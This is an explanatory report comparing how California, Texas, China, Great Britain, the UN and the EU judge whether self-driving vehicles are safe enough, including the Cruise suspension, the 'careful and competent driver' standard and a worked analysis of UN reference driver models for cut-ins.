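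The final rules allow the California DMV to bring in outside experts, and Covington expects it to evaluate the substance of each safety case. The DMV also wrote that it would not rely solely on mileage and would decide each application on its "totality". It can therefore reject a system that has completed the required miles but driven badly. The standard is hard for outsiders to check, however, because companies can redact confidential business information and a decision based on the whole application may not reveal what level of performance was good enough.

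### Objections during the rulemaking

The California DMV took comments on its draft until 9 June 2025 and held a hearing in San Francisco the next day. Manufacturers, consumer and privacy advocates, and local transport agencies attended, according to the department's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The department then published two revised versions for comment, in December 2025 and January 2026.

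Many of the changes reduced what companies must report. The industry collectively objected to expanding the reports of "disengagements", when a system stops driving for any reason, even a routine one. The California DMV agreed that these reports gave little insight into safety and replaced them with reports of system failures. It also dropped a requirement to explain the cause of every hard-braking event. Companies no longer have to submit an updated safety case within 10 business days of a material change, because commenters found "material" unclear and the work burdensome. The DMV can still demand details of particular incidents.

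The department was less accommodating about the safety case. Some commenters complained that the requirement went further than industry definitions, such as the one in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The department rejected that complaint. Others feared that outside reviewers would leak trade secrets, and in response the department promised contracts that bind the reviewers to confidentiality.

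One revision replaced a prescriptive rule with a required result. The draft would have required systems to positively identify emergency vehicles. Commenters argued that a system should instead respond to an active emergency vehicle as traffic law requires, without having to recognise every variation used by every agency. The department accepted this "performance-based approach". However, the manufacturer certifies that its system is designed to respond correctly, and the rule does not specify how often it must do so.

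The dispute continued after the rules were adopted. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, vowed to take legal action, and Covington reported that leading state and federal policymakers had promised to overturn or negate the rules.

### The suspension of Cruise

The most serious test of California's system came on 2 October 2023, under the earlier regulations. A human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

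Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the department's suspension order, the company showed them video that ended when the car first stopped, and the officials learned of the dragging later from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the episode for Cruise and reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened and had not described the dragging aloud. Internet problems had probably prevented some regulators from seeing the full video. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written crash reports to NHTSA.

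On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The main reasons it gave were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver. The PUC suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars, and the company soon halted its driverless operations nationwide.

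In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 in a settlement with the PUC and $1.5 million to NHTSA over the incomplete crash reports. In November Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. These penalties were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the right to operate cost Cruise far more, and in December General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

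The department had no limit on crash rates, so it did not suspend Cruise for exceeding one. The crash exposed a specific and dangerous fault, even though a single crash is little evidence of a fleet's average performance. Misreporting a crash also casts doubt on the rest of a company's evidence, which matters a great deal when the regulator depends on the company for its data.

The 2026 rules address some of these problems. A safety case must describe how the company will investigate a crash and tell outsiders about it, and the DMV can demand video and other records. But a vehicle's mandatory data recorder must preserve only the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian after the impact, so the required recording would not have included that.

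### Restricting or ending permission

A deployment permit has no expiry date, whereas testing permits last two years. The DMV can suspend, revoke or restrict a permit. Restrictions can reduce a company's fleet, limit its area, roads, weather or hours, or require a person in the vehicle. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes these measures as targeted. Officials can use them to respond to a fault that appears only in rain, for example, without closing the whole service.

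The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a deployment permit. Grounds include giving misleading information, failing to answer the DMV's questions, and posing an unreasonable risk to the public. The DMV can act immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information or if its vehicles pose an "imminent hazard", which means severe injury is substantially likely before officials can finish investigating. It can also immediately suspend vehicles covered by an open federal recall of the driving system.

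A company can request a hearing, but an immediate suspension stays in force in the meantime. The director of the DMV, or a department officer the director appoints, hears the case. The DMV must lift the suspension once the company satisfies it that the problem is fixed.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a vehicle apparently break a traffic law while driving itself. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving appeared dangerous. The regulations attach no fine to the notice, and no set number of notices triggers a suspension.

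### Federal, Texan and Chinese rules

US federal self-certification allows an ordinary car with an automated driving system to go on sale with less proof than California requires. The federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, not how well the system drives. California's application reflects this gap in its wording: companies must certify that the driving system meets federal standards, "if any".

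An exemption from those standards covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12-month period. One of the grounds for exemption requires the company to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption. This resembles a performance threshold, but not every exemption depends on it. In 2020 NHTSA let Nuro build delivery vehicles without mirrors or a conventional windscreen under a provision for low-emission vehicles, which requires only that the exemption not unreasonably lower safety. Proposals to raise the cap go back to at least 2017, when the SELF DRIVE Act passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

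Texas relies more heavily on the company's own statement. Under Senate Bill 2807, enacted in 2025, a company needs authorisation from the Texas DMV to run commercial vehicles without a driver. The company must state, among other things, that the vehicles can obey traffic laws and can reach a safe stop if the driving system fails. The law does not require a minimum number of test miles or a safety case, but the state can suspend an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

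In December 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the country's first permits for Level 3 cars, which limited where and how fast two models could drive themselves. A Changan sedan could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic on specified roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox sedan could do so at up to 80 km/h on specified roads in Beijing.

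## Great Britain's standard: as safe as a careful and competent human driver

British ministers apply the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is more definite than the undefined "unreasonable risk" that California's officials work with. The government's draft rules would judge a vehicle by how it drives and would not limit how often it may crash.

### From type approval to authorisation

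Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs type approval and then authorisation before it may drive itself. Type approval covers technical safety, environmental and other standards, and is due to include a new UN regulation on automated driving systems if countries adopt it. For authorisation, the Secretary of State for Transport applies the self-driving test, deciding whether the vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A company is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the test. If the vehicle needs no person ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys.

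In deciding whether a vehicle can travel safely, the Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles, which guides the decision but does not settle it. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose four-year review led to the Act, had recommended a similar duty to "have regard" to a published standard. Their 2022 report, *Automated vehicles*, explained that an authority under such a duty may lawfully depart from the guidance only if it has cogent and compelling reasons.

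The statement must also aim for authorised vehicles to match or exceed the safety of careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The Act lets ministers choose between an "equivalent" level of safety and a "higher" one. Each year the Secretary of State must also publish an assessment of how the whole self-driving fleet is performing, including against the statement.

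### The Law Commissions' three options

The Law Commissions asked the public which of three standards a self-driving vehicle should meet. They received 89 responses, and no option came close to a majority.

| Standard | Responses in favour |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 (25%) |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 (6%) |
| Overall, safer than the average human driver | 24 (27%) |
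| A variation or another approach | 38 (43%) |

Careful and competent drivers cause very few crashes, while the average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, drowsy, distracted or disqualified. Several developers preferred the average as a target. Mobileye, which makes automated driving technology, called it realistic and estimated from US statistics that a human driver has an accident about once every 50,000 hours of driving. Another developer, Five AI, warned that an initial standard set too high would be impossible to prove before deployment and would delay the benefits to the public.

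Insurers and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents wanted the vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver, partly because the promise of safer roads was a main reason for allowing them. The few who preferred the standard of a driver who has no at-fault accidents thought that fault would be easier to quantify than carefulness. Others suggested requiring a fixed percentage cut in casualties, with proposals ranging from 5% to 75%. Cycling UK proposed that a vehicle should never drive in a way that would lose a person points in a driving test.

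The Law Commissions saw a particular difficulty with requiring a fleet only to match the average safety of human drivers. Society prosecutes people who kill by driving drunk or dangerously, and often imprisons them. Under an average standard, a regulator might have to accept an occasional death of the same kind because the fleet's total was still within the permitted limit. The Commissions concluded that the choice of safety level was a political decision for ministers.

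They also insisted that the standard be measurable, though they accepted that nobody could measure a new system's safety precisely before deployment. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA told them that at that stage the standard would be "a guiding philosophy" rather than a test. Once the vehicles were in use, a regulator would compare the harm they caused with the harm caused by human drivers in Great Britain, and would suspend authorisation if the vehicles consistently fell short. The comparison had to use British figures because road death rates in some American states and EU countries are more than four times higher than in Great Britain.

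### Why the draft says "equivalent"

The Department for Transport published its draft statement on 17 June 2026, in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles*. Under the draft, automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. When a previous government proposed much the same level, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against.

The department argued that this standard is already higher than that of average driving and should therefore improve road safety. It noted that Waymo reports far fewer crashes for its vehicles than for human drivers. It thought nobody had defined a "higher than careful and competent" standard, and most of the behaviours that respondents suggested for one also described an ordinary careful driver. The draft UN regulation also uses the careful and competent driver as its standard. The department argued that a higher standard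 in Britain alone would add requirements for developers and delay vehicles that might save lives.

Many of the objections had reached the department in 2025, when it called for evidence and received 80 responses. Its summary, *Automated vehicles*, records that a number of respondents found the standard too low. They argued that it implied accepting the current level of deaths and serious injuries, and was unambitious for machines that don't get distracted and can often detect more than a person can. Some also expected the public to reject vehicles that drove only as well as people.

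The department's reply about delay has merit, since a higher standard saves nobody while it keeps a safer vehicle off the road. Its reply about definitions is weaker. It rejected the higher standard partly because nobody could define or measure it, yet it conceded that the responses had produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. A required percentage improvement over a stated human crash rate would at least have been definite.

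Other respondents mainly complained that the standard was vague. Some said that "careful and competent" means different things to different people and that case law sets no absolute standard. Participants in the department's six public workshops also often found the phrase ambiguous. Several industry respondents thought the comparison with humans was unnecessary because the UN regulation would already require a safety case. The department responded to the complaints about vagueness by describing the driving it expected.

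### The ten principles

When the department asked what careful and competent driving was, most people described conduct, such as anticipating hazards or driving at a suitable speed. Few described it in terms of crash rates. The draft also focuses on conduct, and its ten principles fall into three groups.

- **How the vehicle drives.** Seven principles require it to obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, respond to hazards early, adapt to road and weather conditions, behave predictably, and interact safely with other road users and with the emergency services.
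- **Where it drives.** Two principles require it to operate only within its design limits and to suit the territory in which it will be used. If a developer relies on comparisons with human drivers, the data must come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.
- **What effect it has.** One principle requires it to improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. A vehicle that protected its passengers at the expense of cyclists would not comply.

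The department left cybersecurity, explainability and software updates to other parts of the regulatory system. It also excluded the moment when a vehicle hands control back to a person, because the self-driving test covers only the vehicle's own driving.

Measuring behaviour has practical advantages. An assessor can watch it on every journey, and a developer can reproduce a hazard many times on a track or in simulation. It also reveals faults that crash statistics miss. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, described overtaking a test vehicle that had stopped in a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a parking car was an obstruction. Nobody was hurt, so the event would not appear in a casualty table, but a driving examiner would surely have noted it.

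The principles still contain no measurable thresholds. A vehicle must respond to hazards in a "timely" way, but the draft sets no time limit. One suggestion in the 2025 responses was that automated vehicles should beat the 1.6 seconds that courts regard as a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive and respond to a hazard. At 30 mph, a car travels about 21 m in that time. Another suggestion was to use a model of speed, space, surprise and consequence that has measurable criteria. Such rules would have made the behavioural standard much tighter without requiring any crash statistics.

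### Why there is no numerical target

A workshop participant and a respondent each suggested a numerical safety standard, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or a level of safety similar to that of the best few per cent of drivers. The department gave three reasons for rejecting this approach.

Great Britain has too little data because no self-driving vehicles operate there at scale. The trials and pilots will be small and confined to limited areas, and the department does not expect them to produce enough data for statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term.

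There is also no reliable benchmark. Crash risk differs between types of road, and local figures may be too sparse. Official statistics may not represent the full range of collisions, and some police forces have had problems recording them. The department thought these problems were unlikely to affect national trends noticeably but would make local comparisons less reliable. Any benchmark would also have to be demanding but achievable.

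Finally, the Secretary of State cannot know at authorisation whether a new fleet will meet a casualty target, because collisions, deaths and serious injuries can only be counted after they happen.

The shortage of data is a strong reason not to make a casualty rate the entry test, but the problem with benchmarks is more manageable. The Law Commissions suggested comparing automated vehicles with human drivers after excluding deaths and injuries caused by people who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit. This would represent careful drivers better than an average of all drivers, though not exactly. Local records would still be a problem, because the first fleets will work in particular cities and a national rate may be a poor guide to central London.

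The timing argument does not apply to a target used after deployment, which was the main use the Law Commissions had in mind. The Secretary of State will have to assess in a yearly report how far the fleet is meeting the Act's two aims, and by then some casualty data will be available. Without a number fixed in advance, ministers can decide what counts as "equivalent" after they have seen the results. The department has not yet chosen the measures for these reports. Many respondents wanted near misses and traffic offences included, while several from industry said that near misses were of little use for evaluating a driving system.

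### From good driving to a safe fleet

In the department's view, if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer. Each step depends on further assumptions.

Suppose a driving system crashes once every 5,000 hours, ten times as often as Mobileye's estimate for a human. It would have a 98% chance of completing a 100-hour assessment without a crash, but a fleet of 1,000 such vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would average two crashes a day. If the system crashes because it follows other cars too closely, an assessor will see that within the first hour or so. If it crashes because it misses pedestrians in an unusual kind of glare, the assessment may include no such glare, and the driving may look excellent throughout.

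Simulation and track tests help because engineers can create the glare deliberately, but they must first think of it. Developers of automatic landing face the same difficulty, but they can calculate the probability of a dangerous touchdown from the scatter of ordinary ones. Nobody has an equivalent formula for converting "predictable" or "considerate" driving into a rate of deaths.

Even for people, passing a driving test is an imperfect guide to safety. Respondents pointed to the department's own Cohort 2 study, which found that new drivers become significantly safer in the months after they pass. An examiner can also assume that a human candidate will recognise a child in an unfamiliar costume, whereas software might not. A software fault matters more than a single driver's weakness because every vehicle running the same version has it. Some respondents observed that automated vehicles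 may vary less than human drivers and so be consistently wrong in certain situations.

Self-driving vehicles that are as safe as careful and competent human drivers should reduce casualties if they replace journeys that average drivers would have made. They might not if they mainly attract bus passengers, because buses are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole.

Poor behaviour in assessed situations is therefore a sound reason to refuse authorisation. Good behaviour is useful evidence, but it can't establish on its own that a fleet will be as safe as careful human drivers. The British system relies on monitoring after authorisation to establish that.

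### Driving examiners for machines

Two government agencies have begun turning this standard into an assessment. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs Britain's driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency approves vehicle designs. Together they have developed a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles, based on the framework that driving examiners use to assess human drivers.

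The assessment will first be used to support commercial pilot schemes, by helping to decide applications for vehicle special orders, which allow vehicles that do not meet the usual construction rules on the road. The department expects it to support authorisation decisions later. It would partly address complaints from respondents that the government relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases, which they contrasted with the licensing of human drivers. The consultation paper does not specify how well a vehicle must perform to pass.

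The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific comparison for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane on motorway-type roads. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training programme for examiners at CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors would compare the system's driving with that level in several categories drawn from human driving standards. CBR already has to recognise this level of skill in people, and it is above that of the average motorist. One participant in the British workshops similarly proposed the advanced driving exam as the benchmark. Both benchmarks depend on assessed driving, so neither would show how often a fleet meets a rare condition it cannot handle.

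### Ending the permission

The Act provides for monitoring once a vehicle is in use. According to a document published by UK Parliament, this is to confirm that vehicles still meet the self-driving test, in particular that they can still drive safely and legally. The government will be able to require data and impose civil or regulatory sanctions, and the Act provides for independent investigations.

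The choice of standard affects how a regulator responds to a crash. Under the Law Commissions' scheme, authorities could fine a company or order improvements after any serious incident. But they would not withdraw authorisation if the fleet stayed within its permitted level of harm and the fault seemed unlikely to recur often enough to push the fleet over that level. Under the draft principles, an official would ask whether a careful and competent driver would have behaved as the vehicle did. This test makes it easier to act on one revealing event, such as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, but is less help in deciding how many smaller errors over millions of miles are too many.

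### Pilot permits and London's first robotaxis

The consultation stayed open until September 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). The industry group ITS UK called the draft a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The Institute of the Motor Industry objected that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate driverless vehicles. Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) reported that MPs debated the regulation of these vehicles on 25 November, and that the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that monitoring would continue once they were on the road.

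The government had not announced the outcome of the consultation by then. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, and the full system is due in the second half of 2027.

In the meantime, companies can apply for an automated passenger services permit, which allows pilot services without a driver. The permits have been available since 15 May 2026 under a separate part of the Act, and DVSA runs the scheme. According to an expert comment from the University of Warwick, the permits are temporary, short at first and longer as confidence grows, and officials can vary, suspend or withdraw them for reasons such as serious traffic infractions. They are partly meant to gather experience. Westminster Brief's *Self-driving Vehicles* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords that the Secretary of State must consider whether a permit would help people learn how to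 design these services for disabled and older passengers.

London's first commercial robotaxi service started outside the scheme. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in cars that Transport for London (TfL) had licensed as private hire vehicles, the category that covers minicabs. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that this older route requires a licensed driver at the wheel who is ready to intervene and legally responsible for the journey. The companies could therefore start without proving that the car can drive safely without a human driver. At that point, no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London.

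An applicant for a permit in London also needs TfL's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's more complex roads. Wayve's service will add to the British evidence, but because a driver will be ready to step in, it can show only indirectly what the cars would have done alone.

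## UN and EU vehicle approval: comparing the system with a model of a human driver

The draft British principles describe a careful and competent driver in words, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) also describes one in equations. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems for motorways. These Level 3 systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Their speed limit rose from 60 km/h to 130 km/h in January 2023, but a system that exceeds 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself in an emergency if the driver does not respond.

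To obtain type approval, a manufacturer submits documents and a representative vehicle to a technical service, an organisation that carries out the approval tests. The evidence comes from track tests, drives on public roads and a review of the manufacturer's safety analysis. If the vehicle meets the requirements, the national authority must approve it, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. An authority that withdraws an approval must notify those countries. The vehicle must also prevent the driver from switching on the system if the system can no longer meet the requirements.

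Some requirements are simple numbers. At 60 km/h, a car must normally stay at least 26.7 m behind the vehicle in front, and must avoid hitting that vehicle even if it brakes as hard as it can. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace.

### Preventable and unpreventable crashes

Under the general rule, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Regulators could not prohibit all collisions, because another driver can cut in so closely that nobody could stop in time. They therefore need a way to decide which collisions are preventable.

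An annex to the regulation offers guidance for three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes. It contains two mathematical models of a human driver, called reference driver models. An assessor can simulate the same situation with the automated system and with one of the models. If the model avoids the crash, the crash was preventable and the system should avoid it too.

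Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, set out how the first model handles a cut-in:

1. It ignores a car in the next lane that stays within 0.375 m of the centre of that lane, because drivers normally wander a little.
2. When the car moves further than that, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
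3. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, is under 2 seconds.
4. Its deceleration rises to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds and stays there. This is hard emergency braking, at more than three quarters of the acceleration of gravity.

The second model brakes harder as the danger increases. It predicts the paths of both vehicles and scores the danger from 0 to 1. It slows at up to 4 m/s² if the margin is merely too small for defensive driving, and at up to 6 m/s² if a collision looks imminent. Neither model can steer to avoid a collision.

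### One cut-in, worked through

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when a car doing 80 km/h starts to move into its lane. The difference is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. The first model uses up the gap in three stages:

- **Reacting:** in 1.15 seconds the gap shrinks by 5.56 × 1.15 = 6.4 m.
- **Building up the brakes:** in the next 0.6 seconds the gap would shrink by 3.3 m at a constant speed. The increasing deceleration saves about 0.5 m, leaving 2.9 m to the nearest tenth. The speed difference falls by half of 7.6 × 0.6, or 2.3 m/s, to 3.3 m/s.
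- **Braking fully:** removing the remaining difference takes 3.3² ÷ (2 × 7.6) = 0.7 m.

The total is 10 m, so the model avoids a crash if the gap is at least 10 m when the other car leaves its central zone. An authority that follows the guidance would require an approved system to avoid the crash too. If the other car were 40 km/h slower, the model would need a gap of 24 m.

The regulation also contains a binding formula for cut-ins, which applies later, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the line. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is then more than *v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the speed difference in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second for a delay of less than a third of the model driver's reaction time. In the example, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m. The formula applies only if the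 other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

Whether the model or the formula is stricter depends on how quickly the other car moves sideways. If that car is 1.8 m wide and its lane is 3.5 m wide, it must move about 0.78 m sideways after leaving the central zone to reach the point at which the formula applies. At 1 m/s this takes 0.78 seconds, during which the gap closes by 4.3 m. The formula then requires the system to avoid a crash whenever the initial gap is more than 8.8 m, which is stricter than the model's 10 m. At half that sideways speed, the formula covers only initial gaps above about 13 m, so the model is stricter.

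### The models in 38 real near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues tested whether the two models behave like careful drivers when a car cuts in dangerously. They used recordings from SHRP2, an American study that filmed and measured the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. A search of its database found 685 dangerous cut-ins, three of which were crashes.

An earlier project had reviewed the first 209 near-crashes with usable data and kept 51. It left out cut-ins in slow traffic or on bends, events that did not look dangerous on video, and cases in which the driver was distracted or steered instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues dropped another 13, mostly because the video did not show the other car well enough, leaving 38.

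The researchers reconstructed each event from the video. They then removed the human driver's braking, so that the car kept a constant speed until the model being tested applied the brakes. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
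| Braked while the other car was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first model's three crashes happened when the other car moved across relatively quickly. The model starts reacting only when the car reaches a certain position, and its reaction time is the same however urgent the danger is. Research on rear-end crashes has found that people react faster when a situation is more urgent.

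The second model avoided every crash but may be too sensitive. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. Early braking is a problem in a benchmark because the model might slow down when a neighbouring car wobbles slightly, and so have enough room to avoid a crash when that car suddenly cuts in a second later. The crash would then count as preventable even if a careful person, who would have ignored the wobble, could not have avoided it.

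The sample is small, so three crashes in 24 dangerous events are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 32%. Selecting near-crashes also favours the human drivers because it leaves out events in which they crashed, although there were only three of those among the original 685. However, two thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders, and Olleja and colleagues believed that the group was closer to average, or worse, than to careful and competent. A model of a careful driver should therefore have done at least as well.

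The study therefore seriously weakens the claim that the first model represents a careful driver, at least in quick cut-ins. In the worked example, the gap shrinks by 2.8 m in half a second, which matters at these distances. The model still gives regulators a clear and repeatable minimum, and the binding formula, which is stricter in quick cut-ins, should classify as preventable some crashes that the model would treat as unpreventable. But the two models err in opposite directions, so whether a crash counts as preventable can depend on which one the assessor uses.

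Olleja and colleagues recommended adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, and testing future models on both near-crashes and crashes. GRVA, the UN's working party on automated vehicles, adopted amendments to Regulation 157 in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the amendments concern safety management and the use of a system in more than one territory, not the driver models.

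### The 2026 rules: less testing to a fixed mark

Regulation 157 can rely on a few fixed scenarios because motorway traffic is comparatively simple, but nobody could write a formula for every situation a robotaxi might meet in a city. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two broader sets of rules, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. They cover automated driving at Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

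The new rules keep the competent and careful driver as their standard but change how a manufacturer shows that its system meets it. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the World Forum that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. More depends on three other requirements:

- **A safety management system:** the manufacturer must have procedures for managing safety from development until the system goes out of use, and must submit them to an audit.
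- **A safety case:** it must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, with evidence from simulation, track tests and road trials. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible.
- **In-service monitoring:** the manufacturer must report serious events, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as a feedback loop for regulators.

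In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, much of the regulation has moved from performance-based to management-based. This lets an auditor ask about any hazard, including those that no official test covers, but outsiders can no longer work out whether a vehicle should have avoided a particular crash. Under Regulation 157, anyone can calculate that the first model driver would have avoided a crash when another vehicle cut in from 10 m. Regulation 185 has no comparable calculation, so the verdict on a crash depends more on the manufacturer's argument and the authority's assessment of it.

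That makes the instructions for assessors especially important, but they have gaps. In September 2026 the United Kingdom circulated a paper on inconsistencies in Regulation 185 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Some requirements had no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions didn't correspond to any requirement. The United Kingdom asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section.

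Monitoring after approval depends on finding useful warning signs. The European Commission tested some candidates on SHRP2 data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a crash and a stretch of normal driving, a measure based on following distance would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83% of the time. These results are useful, but most alarms would probably still be false because crashes are so much rarer than normal driving.

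Japan raised a different difficulty in October 2026, concerning the "end-to-end" systems that some companies now use. In these systems, a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. They can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but investigators may struggle to reproduce an error or find its cause. Developers can't explain every decision such a system makes, so its safety case would have to rely more on measured behaviour. Japan proposed identifying the problems before deciding whether the rules need specific requirements for end-to-end systems.

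### When the new rules take effect

Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected start date about a month after the June vote, but the formal procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) began it with a notice dated 30 July 2026, giving the countries in the relevant 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. A country that objects will not be bound, and one that agrees can still choose not to apply the regulation from the first day.

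Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States. The regulation does not take effect in any country by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A member that decides it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing.

The global text may therefore lead to quite different national rules. China is preparing a regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. In July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, possibly adding chapters on safety cases and safety management, and it is taking comments until July 2027. American manufacturers could thus follow much of the UN's method without being legally required to.

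The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, cautioned that they were the start of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

### What "competent and careful" should mean

The countries are also negotiating a guidance document on how to interpret the new rules. It is not meant to create new obligations, but it could strongly influence how strict the central "competent and careful" standard is, because Regulation 185 does not tie that standard to one model or number.

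In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed wording that would let manufacturers choose how to apply the standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver, as in Regulation 157, or examine whether the system behaves as a careful driver would, the approach the British government prefers for its own authorisations. The manufacturer would have to explain its choice and take account of national differences.

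A revised proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, described the competent and careful driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator" and presumed no approach to be better than another. Manufacturers could combine approaches, but they would have to select and interpret any data on human drivers they used appropriately.

The flaws in the existing driver models are a good reason not to make either compulsory for every vehicle. A behavioural assessment can also cover situations that a braking model cannot, such as letting an ambulance pass. But the freedom to choose a method makes results hard to compare. One manufacturer might show that its system crashes less often than a sample of sober, attentive drivers, while another shows that its system leaves sensible gaps and slows down near schools, without comparing crash rates. Both could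 claim to have met the same standard.

Switzerland asked whether the powers that Regulation 185 gives to approval authorities also apply to authorities in countries that receive an already approved vehicle. The United Kingdom replied that the provision concerned only the authority that grants the approval. Under mutual recognition, if that authority accepts a weak interpretation of "competent and careful", its decision could therefore affect roads in many other countries.

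Regulation 185 could be in force for more than a month before countries agree on how to interpret its main safety standard. The guidance went to the World Forum's November 2026 session as an informal document and could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Some countries had wanted to finish it earlier, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

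### EU approval: the manufacturer proposes the level of risk

The EU relies on Regulation 157 for cars in which a person must be ready to take over. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate rules for vehicles that need no such person. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves.

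The vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", a phrase that California also uses but leaves undefined. The EU defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation. A driverless shuttle that replaces a bus would therefore have to match the safety of buses, which is harder than matching that of cars.

The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, meaning the level of remaining risk it will treat as acceptable. It must take into account accident data where available, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the technology. A footnote gives an "indicative" figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. The manufacturer may use another measure or method if it can show the result avoids unreasonable risk.

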